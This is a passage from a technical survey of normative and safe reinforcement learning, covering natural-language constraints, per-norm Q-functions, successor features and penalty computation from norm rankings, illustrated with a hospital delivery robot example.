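Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, created HazardWorld, a benchmark for agents that receive written constraints. They gave crowd workers a short specification, such as a dangerous type of tile and the number of times a person may step on it, and asked them to explain the rule to someone else. This produced 984 sentences for a grid world with lava, water and grass, and 2,381 for a simulated robot. The sentences cover three kinds of constraint:

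| Kind | Example from the grid world | What the agent has to track |
|---|---|---|
| Budgetary | "You can get in lava, but only once." | Number of visits |
| Relational | "Always stay 1 step away from lava" | Present distance |
| Sequential | "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." | Whether the trigger has occurred |

Their constraint interpreter combines the sentence with the agent's 7 × 7 view and predicts which cells are forbidden. It also predicts from the sentence how many violations the rule allows. For sequential constraints, a recurrent network stores information about past states, so that water becomes forbidden after the agent has walked on grass. Instead of the text itself, the policy network receives the map of forbidden cells, the predicted limit, and a count of violations relative to the limit.

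The researchers first trained the interpreter on data from random exploration, using the true constraints as labels. They then trained the policy on the interpreter's predicted costs. For comparison, they trained a single network that had no interpreter and took both the observation and the text as input.

In the grid-world test, the researchers changed the reward for collecting a key from 3 to −3 and gave the agent sentences it had not seen. The agent with the interpreter had fewer violations beyond the limit than the single network, which also earned little reward in most cases. Yang, Hu and colleagues report up to 11 times the reward of existing approaches and up to 1.8 times fewer violations across the benchmark. The agent could also follow several sentences at once after training on one at a time, because the researchers could add the maps of forbidden cells together.

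The new sentences expressed the same constraints as those in training, so the test measures whether an agent understands a new wording of a familiar rule, which is easier than following a new rule. Training the interpreter also required true violation labels, so someone still had to define each constraint exactly.

### Judging a whole run

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, replaced the map of forbidden cells with a model that evaluates the agent's entire history. Their rules can involve sequences, counts and simple calculations. In one, the agent has 20 health points, loses 3 on one kind of dangerous tile and 2 on another, and must not die.

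The model has one encoder for trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and one for sentences. Training moves the embedding of a trajectory closer to the embeddings of the sentences it violates and further from those of the others. Training also separates the step where the violation occurs from all earlier steps in the trajectory. When the agent acts, the model compares the agent's history with the sentence and reports a violation if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

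A second component predicts a total cost from the sentence and learns to divide it among the steps before the violation. The agent then receives a cost of 1 at a predicted violation and a smaller cost at each earlier step, depending on how much that step seems to contribute to the violation.

Dong and colleagues trained agents with three safe reinforcement learning algorithms, using either the true violation cost or the model's predictions. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation:

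| Algorithm | Grid, true cost | Grid, predicted cost | Robot, true cost | Robot, predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% | 26% | 19% |
| CPPO-PID | 40% | 28% | 35% | 11% |
| FOCOPS | 58% | 48% | 41% | 10% |

Rewards were about the same in most cases. The predictions worked better than the true cost because they warned the agent earlier, while the true cost arrived only at the moment of violation, when the episode also ended. When the researchers removed the step costs, violations rose in five of the six settings. In the sixth, violations fell slightly, but the reward dropped by about half. The advantage comes largely from the earlier feedback, which doesn't depend on having a written rule. *TraCeS* (2025), for example, learns to assign blame to single steps without any text, using labels marking whole trajectories as acceptable or not.

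The judge was fairly accurate. It found 98% of violations, and its reported scores imply that about 19% of its alarms were false. However, a program generated the sentences from templates, and the researchers randomly split the trajectory-sentence pairs between training and testing, so a test sentence could have appeared in training with another trajectory. Dong and colleagues also applied the trained model to a new grid layout without further training, and agents there violated their constraints about as rarely as agents trained on true costs.

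Step costs can penalise behaviour that the rule allows. For the rule "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", the model assigned a relatively large cost to touching lava, even though the rule permits it. If the model assigned a cost of 0.2 to washing the robot's wheels and the penalty was 4, the robot would be penalised 0.8 for each washing, even on trips that never go near the ward. An ordinary value function lowers the value of washing only where washing makes the rest of the trip worse.

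### Value functions that take the sentence as input

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, trained teams of agents with a value function for costs, V(s, e), whose inputs include an embedding of the sentence stating the rule. A second value function predicts the task reward. Like per-norm Q-functions, this design keeps violations separate from reward, but it uses one violation function for many rules.

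A language model first shortens the rule, and an encoder turns the result into e. A hand-written program describes each agent's observations in words, and a small language model outputs 1 if the agent is violating the rule and 0 if not. The predicted cost is this output multiplied by a score for how closely the rule and the description match.

The researchers tested the system, called SMALL, on grid worlds, simulated robots and driving under four rules from the UK Highway Code. It reduced violations in all three settings but did not eliminate them, and in some driving tests it also earned 10–15% less reward. They then changed parts of the system in a task with two simulated walking robots:

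| Version | Reward | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence as an input, but no predicted costs | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Full system | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Random numbers instead of the sentence's embedding | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| Encoder without extra training on constraints | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Raw observations instead of filtered descriptions | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Matching score alone, without the yes-or-no answer | 5.1 | 4.8 |

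In the first row, the agents received the sentence as input but no penalty for violating it, and the text alone was not enough to make them comply. In the last row, the agents broke the rule slightly less often than with the full system but earned less than half the reward. The matching score measures whether a situation is relevant to the rule, so without the yes-or-no answer, agents are penalized for being near a hazard even when they avoid it.

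Wang and colleagues take the result with random numbers as confirmation that the improvement comes from understanding language. But the embedding is an input to both the cost formula and the value function. A random embedding probably matches few observations, which would remove most of the predicted costs. Testing whether the value function itself uses the sentence would require keeping the costs correct and randomising only the value function's input.

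In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a Q-function on camera images, a robot arm's own state and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". A pretrained vision-language model encodes all three together. The Q-function predicts the smallest future safety margin, such as the distance to the named object minus a minimum distance, so a brief violation counts even if the rest of the run is safe. A separate controller proposes actions without using the sentence. If a proposed action's Q-value is too low, a safety filter replaces it with a similar action whose value is high enough.

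In a block-placing task, the filter reduced collisions with named objects from 76% to 46% of episodes, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped fell from 62% to 6%. The filter did better at enforcing the order in which the arm picked up three coloured blocks. The researchers had arranged the blocks so that the controller always reached for the wrong one, and with the filter the arm followed the correct order in 80% of episodes.

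To test whether the filter responded to the sentence or simply avoided everything, they steered the arm towards a named object in one run and towards an unnamed one in another:

| Task and objects | Hits the named object | Touches the unnamed object |
|---|---|---|
| Placing, objects from training | 26% | 74% |
| Placing, new objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, objects from training | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping, new objects | 56% | 70% |

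With new objects in the placing task, the difference between the two rates shrank from 48 percentage points to 8, so the sentence had little effect on which object the arm touched. The filter generalised better to new block colours. With three blocks, the order was correct in 82% of episodes, but with four blocks the rate fell from 64% to 44%. All these tests used the sentence patterns from training with new nouns or colours. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that their filter handles only the types of constraint it was trained on.

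They computed the safety margins from exact distances in the simulator because the vision-language models they tried as judges were too unreliable. The best of the eleven, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of failures and correctly passed 95.2% of safe images. Two models detected no failures. If the delivery robot learned from a judge that missed 43.6% of violations at random, a penalty of 4 would average about 2.26. The ward would then be worth 6.74, and the robot would enter it with wet wheels.

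### Written principles for language models

A language model also acts step by step when it writes an answer. Its state is the prompt and the text it has written so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A developer can state a norm for the model as a written principle, such as "Do not name the patient."

*RewardAnything* (2025) defines a principle-following reward model as a function S(P, Q, X) that scores how well a finished answer X to a prompt Q follows a principle P, so the same answer can score well under one principle and badly under another. The paper requires such a model to generalise to unseen principles, and introduces RABench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models adapt their judgments to principles stated in ordinary language.

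The choice of principles affects the quality of a reward model's scores. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) compared principles that reward models had written themselves with a filtered set. The models' own principles barely helped. With the filtered set, results on a benchmark of difficult chat comparisons rose from 75.9 to 77.8 for one model and from 64.0 to 68.0 for another. But the researchers needed to know the right answers in advance, because they kept only principles that led to correct scores.

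A value function predicts how an unfinished answer will turn out. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) defines the value of a partial answer as the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the language model continues in its usual way. Suppose the hospital robot is writing a message and has reached "The parcel is for". If 6 of 10 continuations would name the patient, the partial answer has a value of 0.4. The robot can then choose a different phrase before it breaks the rule.

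This value function takes the prompt and the partial answer as inputs, but not a principle. One fixed standard of safety determines its training labels, so it cannot respond to a new principle, and a test on unseen principles would not apply to it.

A developer could build a norm-conditioned version, V(Q, Y; P), where Y is the partial answer, by combining the two kinds of model. The language model would complete each partial answer several times, and the reward model would score the completions under many principles. The average score under P would be the training target for V. This is another use of relabelling, because the same ten completions might give a value of 0.4 under "Do not name the patient" and 1 under "Write in English". The developer would have to leave some principles out of training to test whether the function generalises to them. The function would also learn any mistakes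 in the reward model's scores.

Such a function could be least accurate where the principle matters most. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) points out that learned value functions misjudge text that differs from the base model's usual output. Guiding the model to follow a principle it rarely follows by itself produces such text. The paper's remedy is to repeatedly generate text using the current value function as a guide and retrain the function on that text.

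Two other methods guide the text as the model writes it. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) uses a written principle to adjust the probabilities of the next token, because models often fail to follow a principle that is only in the prompt. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains a separate scorer for each objective, such as accuracy or engagement in mathematical answers, and uses the scorers to choose each step, so adding an objective would require another scorer.

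### Sentences compared with formulas

People without training in logic can write and change norms expressed as sentences. A nurse can replace "ward" with "kitchen" in a norm without defining an automaton or adding an input to the network. Unlike a new index, a new sentence shares words with familiar ones. Sentences can also express rules for which nobody has a reliable label, such as "Be considerate to patients."

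However, a sentence may not determine what counts as a violation. The rule about wet wheels has at least two readings:

| Reading | Violation specification |
|---|---|
| Stay out for the rest of the run | ◇(wash ∧ ◇ward) |
| Stay out until the wheels are dry | ◇(wash ∧ (¬dry U ward)) |

Suppose the robot washes its wheels at step 1, the wheels are dry at step 3, and the robot enters the ward at step 5. It breaks the rule on the first reading but not on the second. A designer who writes the rule as a formula has to choose one reading. With a text encoder, the reading depends on the training data, and the nurse can't look up which one applies. The rule's wording also leaves open whether seven steps in the ward count as one violation or seven.

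Similarly, one HazardWorld worker wrote "Do not touch the water or water will become risky", which sounds like a ban on touching water at all. But under the workers' instructions for this kind of rule, a tile became dangerous only after someone had touched the trigger, so the first touch should be allowed.

The norm state also becomes harder to check. With an automaton, an engineer can see that a duty is "open" and test every transition. In Dong and colleagues' model, the record of the past is a list of 512 numbers, none of which stands for "wheels washed". If the robot wrongly enters the ward, the engineer can't easily tell whether the error is in the model's record of the washing or in its interpretation of the rule. HazardWorld's interpreter is easier to inspect because an engineer can compare its map of forbidden cells with the correct one.

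A designer can combine the two by having a language model translate the sentence into a formula. *LogicGuard* (2025) cites earlier systems that translate ordinary language into temporal logic and use the result to filter out unsafe actions. The nurse could confirm which reading of "after" she meant before the robot starts, and an automaton would then track the norm exactly. The network could take the remaining formula as its input, as in LTL2Action. This approach works only for rules whose terms have labels. "Be considerate to patients" would still need a learned judge, which would miss some violations and raise some false alarms.

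## A separate Q-function for each norm

Once each rule has its own violation signal, whether from an automaton or from a learned judge, a designer can train a per-norm function Qᵢ on each signal, alongside a task function Q₀. In the most common version, the agent takes the action with the highest total after subtracting the penalties rᵢ:

Q₀(s, a) − r₁Q₁(s, a) − r₂Q₂(s, a) − …

The separate predictions make the robot's choices easier to inspect. If it avoids the ward, an engineer can see whether the reason was a low delivery value or an expected violation. But the number of future violations depends on what the robot does after the action, and separately trained functions may be based on different assumptions about that later behavior.

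### One function for all the norms

The smallest version of the design has two functions, one that learns the task and one that learns violations of the whole normative system. Neufeld called this version norm-guided reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*. Whenever the agent acts, a theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions from logical rules) checks whether the norms forbid that action in that state. The norm function receives a fixed negative reward if they do and 0 otherwise.

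With the prover, the designer does not have to list every forbidden action. In a version of Pac-Man, the only duty was to be benevolent. Under two constitutive norms, eating a person was not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person. The prover derived a ban on eating blue ghosts from the duty and these two norms.

Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games on a 5 × 3 grid with one ghost and tested them in 1,000 more. An agent without a norm function ate 0.851 ghosts per game, and an agent with one ate 0.142. The result was the same whether the agent added the two functions with weights or always put the norms first. When Neufeld also filtered out forbidden actions during play, the agent ate only 0.001 ghosts per game. The filter alone eliminated violations, but the agent won only 46.6% of games, compared with 86.3% when it also had the norm function. The norm function lets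 the agent plan around forbidden actions, whereas a filter reacts only when one is available.

Neufeld then added a permission to eat blue ghosts. This left no violations to predict, so the norm function was zero everywhere and the agents played exactly like the one without norms. In a larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost, the permission covered only the blue one, but at first the agent still avoided both. This was because the functions there were weighted sums of a few features, one of which was the number of ghosts nearby, regardless of colour. After Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ghosts per game.

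A single function for all norms also treats every forbidden action alike. Suppose the robot ought to wait at the ward door, and ought to sound a warning if it doesn't wait. Driving in with a warning and driving in silently carry the same penalty, because the prover forbids both as alternatives to waiting. The agent also has no reason to avoid conflicts between norms, because the prover reports no violation when a stronger norm overrides a weaker one. Neufeld considers this right when the agent didn't cause the conflict, as when a parent speeds to get a dying child to hospital, but not when the agent's own actions led to it.

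*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* also uses two functions, Q_R for reward and Q_V for violations. Its violation signal comes from a program called the judge, which contains models of stakeholders such as a taxi company and the police. For each norm, the judge weighs their arguments about whether the norm applies in the current state, and adds −1 to the signal if the agent has broken a norm that does. In the thesis's example, a driverless taxi approaches a customer in a city with a limit of 50 km/h. A parking spot is nearby, so the taxi may not stop on the road:

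| Action | Q_R | Q_V |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The taxi first discards every action whose Q_V is below the highest available, then picks the remaining action with the highest Q_R, so it drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. In a simulated version on a 10 × 10 grid, the taxi learned to finish its trip without a violation and earned 77 of a possible 79 points.

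In this design, Q_R and Q_V can also take the status of each norm as an input, which makes them norm-conditioned as well as separate. An operator can set a norm to "on" or "off", or leave the decision to the judge. In one test, the speed limit had a 10% chance of being switched on even where an exception would have lifted it, and the taxi learned to comply. Both functions can respond to a change in a norm's status, but according to the thesis, nobody can add a new norm after training.

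### One function for each norm

With a separate Q-function for each norm, a designer can change one norm's weight without changing the others. Neufeld and colleagues use this design for the ordered normative restraining bolts they introduce in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. The weighted sum of the violation signals and the ordinary reward equals the penalised reward of the earlier restraining bolts. The new bolts are "ordered" because the designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm computes the penalties from that ranking, as the next section describes.

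Each Q-function takes the state of every norm as input, not only the state of its own norm. This is necessary because an open duty to deliver medicine can change the robot's route and therefore how many times it enters the ward.

To suspend a norm, the agent multiplies its weight by a switch f(i, t), which is 1 if norm i is in force at time t and 0 otherwise:

Q₀(s, a) − f(1, t) r₁Q₁(s, a) − f(2, t) r₂Q₂(s, a) − …

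Neufeld and colleagues say that the remaining penalties may need recomputing after such a change, but that the part of the preparation that takes the most computation does not need repeating. The switch affects only the choice of action, so the automata keep running. If the hospital suspends an open medicine duty and reinstates it an hour later, the robot still has to deliver the medicine.

### Switching between functions

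An agent can also switch between its Q-functions instead of adding them up. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), an agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. It can push people off the bridge, and anyone who falls into the water drowns without help. A reasoning module uses rules such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" to determine which obligations the agent has at each step.

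Dargasz distinguishes moral goals from moral constraints. Rescuing someone is a moral goal, and when it is binding, a network trained only for rescues takes control and the delivery stops. Not pushing anyone off the bridge is a moral constraint. If only constraints are binding, the delivery network keeps control, but a filter removes any action that another network rates as too likely to push someone. This design doesn't need a number for how many deliveries a rescue is worth. If two obligations conflict, the agent follows a ranking that it learns from feedback. The feedback comes from a program called the moral judge, which identifies the obligation the agent neglected and the reason for it.

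The test used a map on which one person walked across the bridge while another walked along the shore and could fall in. The judge taught the agent to put the rescue first. The agent delivered the package in all 1,000 episodes and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which someone was in the water. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, and the two obligations conflicted in 44 episodes. Dargasz concludes that the agent pushed people only when following the ranking required it.

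Whether two obligations conflict depends partly on how the agent represents them. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the design, without experiments, in which one filter enforces all obligations. In that version, an obligation allows any action that begins some way of fulfilling it. Suppose two routes to a drowning person are equally fast, but taking one would push a bystander off the bridge. The filter keeps the harmless route. In Dargasz's version, the rescue goal allows only the action that the rescue network selects. If the network selects the harmful route, the agent registers a conflict and, with the rescue ranked first, pushes the bystander off the bridge.

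Dargasz trained the networks in separate loops, each with its own reward. A new obligation therefore needs a new rule and perhaps a new network, while the other networks can stay as they are. But the delivery network learned its values on trips where no filter intervened. The agent could head for a bridge where somebody is standing, because pushing that person was not penalized when the delivery network was trained. It would then have to wait there while another bridge was free.

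### When each function assumes its own best policy

The same difficulty arises when the agent adds up its Q-functions. Ordinary Q-learning updates a function with the value of the best next action. If each function uses the next action that is best for its own norm, its values are those of an agent that follows only that norm from then on.

Suppose the hospital bans the robot from the ward and the kitchen, with a penalty of 10 for entering either. At a junction, the robot can go left into a storeroom with two exits, one through the ward and one through the kitchen. It can also go right, along a crowded corridor where it has a 30% chance of being pushed into the ward and a 30% chance of being pushed into the kitchen. The delivery reward is the same both ways, and there is no discounting.

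| Choice | Ward function × 10 | Kitchen function × 10 | Predicted total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Right | −3 | −3 | −6 | −6 |

The ward function assigns a value of 0 to going left because the robot could then leave through the kitchen. The kitchen function also assigns it 0 because the robot could leave through the ward. Each value is correct by itself, but the robot can't achieve both because it must use one of the exits. It goes left and loses 10 instead of 6.

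Errors of this kind always make an action look too good, because the best total that a single policy can achieve is at most the sum of the best results for each objective separately. The robot chooses wrongly when it overestimates one action more than another, so it tends to move into places where its objectives will later conflict.

Neither exit in the storeroom is best for both norms, so the storeroom does not meet the condition under which Neufeld and colleagues guarantee a maximally compliant policy. That condition concerns only the norms, but a single norm can cause the same error when it conflicts with the task.

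Suppose a robot can earn 6 by taking route A. Route B leads to a fork, where the robot can take a side corridor and earn 2, or go through the ward and earn 10 with a penalty of 9. Route B is worth 2, because going through the ward yields only 10 − 9 = 1. But if each Q-function is computed for its own best policy, the task function gives route B a value of 10, because its policy goes through the ward, and the ward function predicts no violations, because its policy takes the side corridor. The total is 10, so the robot chooses route B. At the fork it compares 2 with 1, takes the side corridor, and earns 2 instead of 6.

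Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, analysed agents of this kind. Several subagents each learn a Q-function for their own reward, and an arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum. They showed that the agent can behave suboptimally as a whole if each subagent uses Q-learning separately. Their remedy is to train the subagents with Sarsa, a method named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. For a per-norm function, the update is:

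Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ vᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ]

As before, vᵢ is 1 if the step violates norm i. Unlike in Q-learning, a′ is the action the robot actually takes next, and it is the same for every function. All the functions then predict the results of one joint policy, so their weighted sum is the value of that policy under the penalised reward. Russell and Zimdars proved that the agent as a whole reaches an optimal policy this way if it explores enough and gradually stops exploring.

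If the robot always leaves the storeroom through the ward, the ward function's prediction for going left rises to one violation, and the total falls to −10. If it chooses each exit with equal probability, each function predicts half a violation and the total is still −10. In both cases the robot learns to go right. On the other map, the task function's value for route B falls to 2 because the robot takes the side corridor at the fork, so the robot learns to choose A.

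### When a norm is lifted

Joint training solves the problem for one set of penalties, but it ties every function to the behaviour that those penalties produce. After training with the ward ban in force, the robot has these values:

| Decision | Task reward | Ward violations | Total at penalty 9 | Total at penalty 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction: route A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Junction: route B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
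| Fork: side corridor | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fork: ward | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

When the hospital lifts the ban, route B becomes worth 10. At the fork the robot would choose correctly, because removing the penalty raises the stored value for the ward from 1 to 10. But at the junction, route B still has a value of 2. The task function learned that value from a robot that turned into the side corridor, and removing the penalty doesn't change it. The robot therefore takes route A and never reaches the fork.

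This case limits what Neufeld and colleagues can claim for suspension. Their formula for choosing actions uses the values of one joint policy for all the functions, so it has the same problem. Recomputing the penalties doesn't help, since the ward ban was the only norm and its penalty is already zero. Suspending a norm immediately affects any choice between complying with it and breaking it, but doesn't guarantee the best behaviour under the new norms when an earlier decision depends on that choice.

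If the stored values are exact, however, choosing actions by the weighted sum can't do worse than the old policy. With any new penalties, the sum is the correct value of continuing with that policy. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, an agent that picks the best action according to a policy's values does at least as well as that policy. The robot may miss the 10 it could earn through the ward, but it still earns the 6 it earned before.

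Reinstating a norm can cause a similar error. Suppose the robot trained without the ban and route A earns only 1.5. For route B, the robot has stored predictions of a reward of 10 and one violation. When the ban returns, the total for B drops to 1 and the robot chooses A, although it could earn 2 by taking B and the side corridor.

Neufeld and colleagues tested suspending a norm with their merchant. Cutting wood was forbidden, with a penalty of 88.1. After 15 steps, a permission took effect that let the merchant cut wood if it had none. They gave the permission its own Q-function, with a weight of the same size and the opposite sign, to cancel the penalty. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut wood from the second once the permission was active, and then obeyed the ban again.

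The evidence for this is a single trajectory, with no comparison to a merchant trained for the new norms from the start. The merchant's choice of whether to cut a tree it has reached is also similar to the choice the robot gets right at the fork. Testing for the error at the junction would require a map on which the permission makes a different route worthwhile, for example by making a distant group of trees profitable.

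The agent also can't take scheduled changes to a norm into account, because the switch f(i, t) multiplies the norm's entire predicted future by its status at the present step. The delivery robot would start the detour even if the ward were due to open one step later, as it would with the earlier Q-function that assumed a permanent ban.

### Successor features and stored policies

The robot could respond to a lifted ban without retraining if it also kept the values of a policy that uses the ward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017) developed a method of this kind in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that each step's reward is a weighted sum of features φ, which might be the delivery reward, ward violations and kitchen violations. The features stay the same when the weights w change.

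The successor features of a policy π are the expected discounted sums of these features if the agent takes action a and then follows π:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

The value of the policy under any weights w is then the dot product w · ψ^π(s, a). With a weight of 1 on delivery and −9 on ward violations, this equals the earlier total. A task function and per-norm functions trained on one joint policy are therefore the successor features of that policy.

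What the method adds is a library of several policies. When the weights change, the agent computes the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value overall. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. Suppose the robot stores one policy that it learned with the ward ban and one that it learned without it:

| Ward penalty | Route A | Route B under the policy learned with the ban | Route B under the policy learned without it | Choice |
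|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | A |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 | B |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 | B |

All four choices are correct, although the robot never trained with a penalty of 5 or 3. The calculation uses one policy at a time, so unlike the functions with separate policies, it can't combine a reward earned in the ward with a violation count from the side corridor.

If the stored values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library from every state. It can be better than all of them, because the agent can follow different stored policies at different stages. If the values are wrong by up to ε, the agent can do worse than the best stored policy by up to 2ε / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 can lead to a loss of up to 2.

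None of this guarantees the best policy for the new weights. Barreto and colleagues also give a bound on the loss relative to the best policy, which grows with the difference between the new weights and the closest weights used in training. Suppose the robot has stored only the policy for a penalty of 9 and the penalty drops to 0. With γ = 0.9, the bound is at least 180, which is too loose to be useful on a map where no route earns more than 10. The robot actually loses 4 by choosing route A.

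A library that covers each norm separately may lack the policy the robot needs. Suppose route B now passes through the ward and then the kitchen to earn 10, with a penalty of 9 for each room, and the robot can turn back before either room to earn 2. The robot has stored a policy for days when only the ward ban is lifted, which goes through the ward and turns back at the kitchen, and another for days when only the kitchen ban is lifted, which turns back at the ward. When the hospital lifts both bans, route B is still worth only 2 under either policy, so the robot chooses route A for 6 and misses the 10 it could earn on route B.

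Storing a policy for every combination of ten norms would require 1,024 policies. Many combinations may lead to the same behaviour, so fewer may be enough, but the designer has to find out which combinations need their own policy. The preparation that Neufeld and colleagues use to compute penalties could help, because it finds the values of every policy that is best under some set of positive penalties. In the example with one ban, going through the ward is best for any penalty below 4, so its values would be among the results. An agent that kept those values could switch to the ward route when the hospital lifts the ban.

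A new norm requires more work, because the library contains no prediction of its violations. The robot can learn a new per-norm function for each stored policy without changing the existing functions. But it learned those policies before the norm existed. Suppose the hospital bans a passage on route A, and there is a short detour that no stored policy uses. The robot then values route A as if it will have to break the new ban, and may give up the route even though it could take the detour.

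A single network that takes the penalties as input can also replace the library, as in envelope Q-learning. Borsa and colleagues similarly combined successor features with a task description as input. Using a single network removes the need to choose which policies to store but brings back the problem of interpolating between the penalties used in training.

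## Penalties, priorities and forbidden actions

Whether an agent has one Q-function or several, its designer has to decide how a predicted violation affects the choice of action. The weighted sum used in most of the examples so far subtracts a penalty for each violation. With a lexicographic order, the agent compares actions on the most important norm first, uses the next norm only to break ties, and considers the task last. The designer can also remove forbidden actions from the options before the agent compares them.

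Suppose the robot is at the depot and the ward ban is in force:

| Situation | Weighted sum, penalty 4 | Lexicographic order | Entering the ward removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delivery is worth 10 | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| The delivery is worth 100 | Ward | Detour | Detour |
| On the detour, a crowd pushes the robot into the ward once in 10,000 trips | Detour | Stays at the depot | Detour |
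| A more important norm requires the robot to enter | Enters if that norm's penalty is large enough | Enters | Cannot enter |

Each method gives a result in at least one row that the hospital may not want. The weighted sum lets the robot break the ban if a parcel is valuable enough, the lexicographic order stops all deliveries because of a tiny risk, and removing the forbidden action keeps the robot out even when it should go in.

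### Computing the smallest penalties

A designer often knows which norm matters more but not which penalties will make the agent behave accordingly. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld and colleagues compute the penalties in two stages from a ranking of the norms.

The first stage is convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, the best return available from there, and keeps updating it from the values of the next states until it stops changing. Convex hull value iteration stores a set of lists for each state instead. Each list gives the expected reward and the expected violations of each norm under one policy, and the set covers every policy that is best for some combination of penalties. For the robot at the depot, an update works like this:

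1. Take the list for the next state. From inside the ward, the robot expects a reward of 10 and no further violations, or (10, 0).
2. Multiply it by the discount factor, which gives (9, 0).
3. Add the result of the step itself. Entering the ward is one violation, so the list becomes (9, −1).
4. If the action can lead to several states, add up their lists, weighted by probability. Here there is only one.
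5. Merge the result with the lists for the other actions, here (6.561, 0) for the detour, and drop any list that is not the best for some penalty.

Both lists stay in the set because the ward route is best at penalties below 2.439 and the detour is best at penalties above that. A slower ward route with the list (8, −1) would not stay in the set, because (9, −1) is better at every penalty.

The ranking then picks out a target policy π\*. It has the fewest violations of the top norm, the fewest violations of the second norm among the policies that achieve this, and so on, with the task reward last. The second stage finds the penalties with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum under a list of linear inequalities:

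minimise r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

subject to V(π\*) ≥ V(π) + ε for every other policy π in the set, with every rᵢ above 0

Here V is a policy's reward minus its penalties, and ε is a small safety margin. The inequalities must hold in every possible starting state. The ward ban has one inequality, 6.561 ≥ 9 − r + ε, so the smallest penalty is 2.439 + ε, just above the threshold found earlier by comparing the two routes. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under the computed penalties follows the ranking.

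The first stage can take enormous computation because the set can contain a policy for every way of assigning an action to each state. With 4 actions and 100 states, that is 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, policies. Each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states. Unlike Q-learning, value iteration also requires a model of where each action leads.

A weighted sum can't produce every compromise, either. Suppose three routes earn rewards of 0, 4 and 10, with 0, 1 and 2 violations respectively. The middle route beats the first only if the penalty per violation is below 4, and beats the third only if it is above 6, so no penalty makes the middle route the best choice. A weighted sum can still enforce a ranking, but a hospital that prefers the middle route can't use one to select it.

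### Why a lower-ranked norm can need a larger penalty

Neufeld and colleagues applied the method to the merchant who had to cross a dangerous area to reach the market before sunset. Meeting the deadline ranked first and avoiding danger ranked second. The program set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. Setting them took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory, for two norms on a small map.

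The penalties seem to be the wrong way round. Neufeld and colleagues don't comment on this, but a likely explanation is that a penalty has to outweigh what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, and this gain has little to do with the norm's rank. The task already gives the merchant a reason to meet the deadline, because it sells its goods at the market, but also a reason to break the other norm, because the second dangerous area leads to more resources.

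The same thing can happen to the robot. Suppose the hospital ranks delivering medicine before the alarm above staying out of wards, every route to the patient passes through one ward, and there is no discounting:

| Plan | Task reward | Missed deadlines | Ward entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deliver through one ward | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Deliver, and enter a second ward for another parcel | 22 | 0 | 2 |

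The ranking selects the second plan, which beats the third only if the penalty for entering a ward is above 12. With a ward penalty of 12, the second plan is worth −2, so the penalty for missing the deadline must be above 2, or the robot would stay at the depot. The smallest penalties that work are therefore just over 12 for the less important norm and just over 2 for the more important one. Without a deadline, the robot would stay at the depot, much as the merchant circled near its home.

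A small change in the rewards can make penalties computed this way too small. If the other parcel becomes worth 13 instead of 12, the robot enters the second ward. So the program has to run again whenever the map or the rewards change. The penalties also don't measure how much each norm matters.

Computed penalties can still improve on guesswork. For the merchant's two norms about dangerous areas and bandits, the program calculated that penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 were enough, whereas the researchers had earlier used 5 and 120.

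### The car that never leaves the garage

An agent could also follow the ranking directly by using a lexicographic order, so that no gain can outweigh a violation and nobody has to compute penalties.

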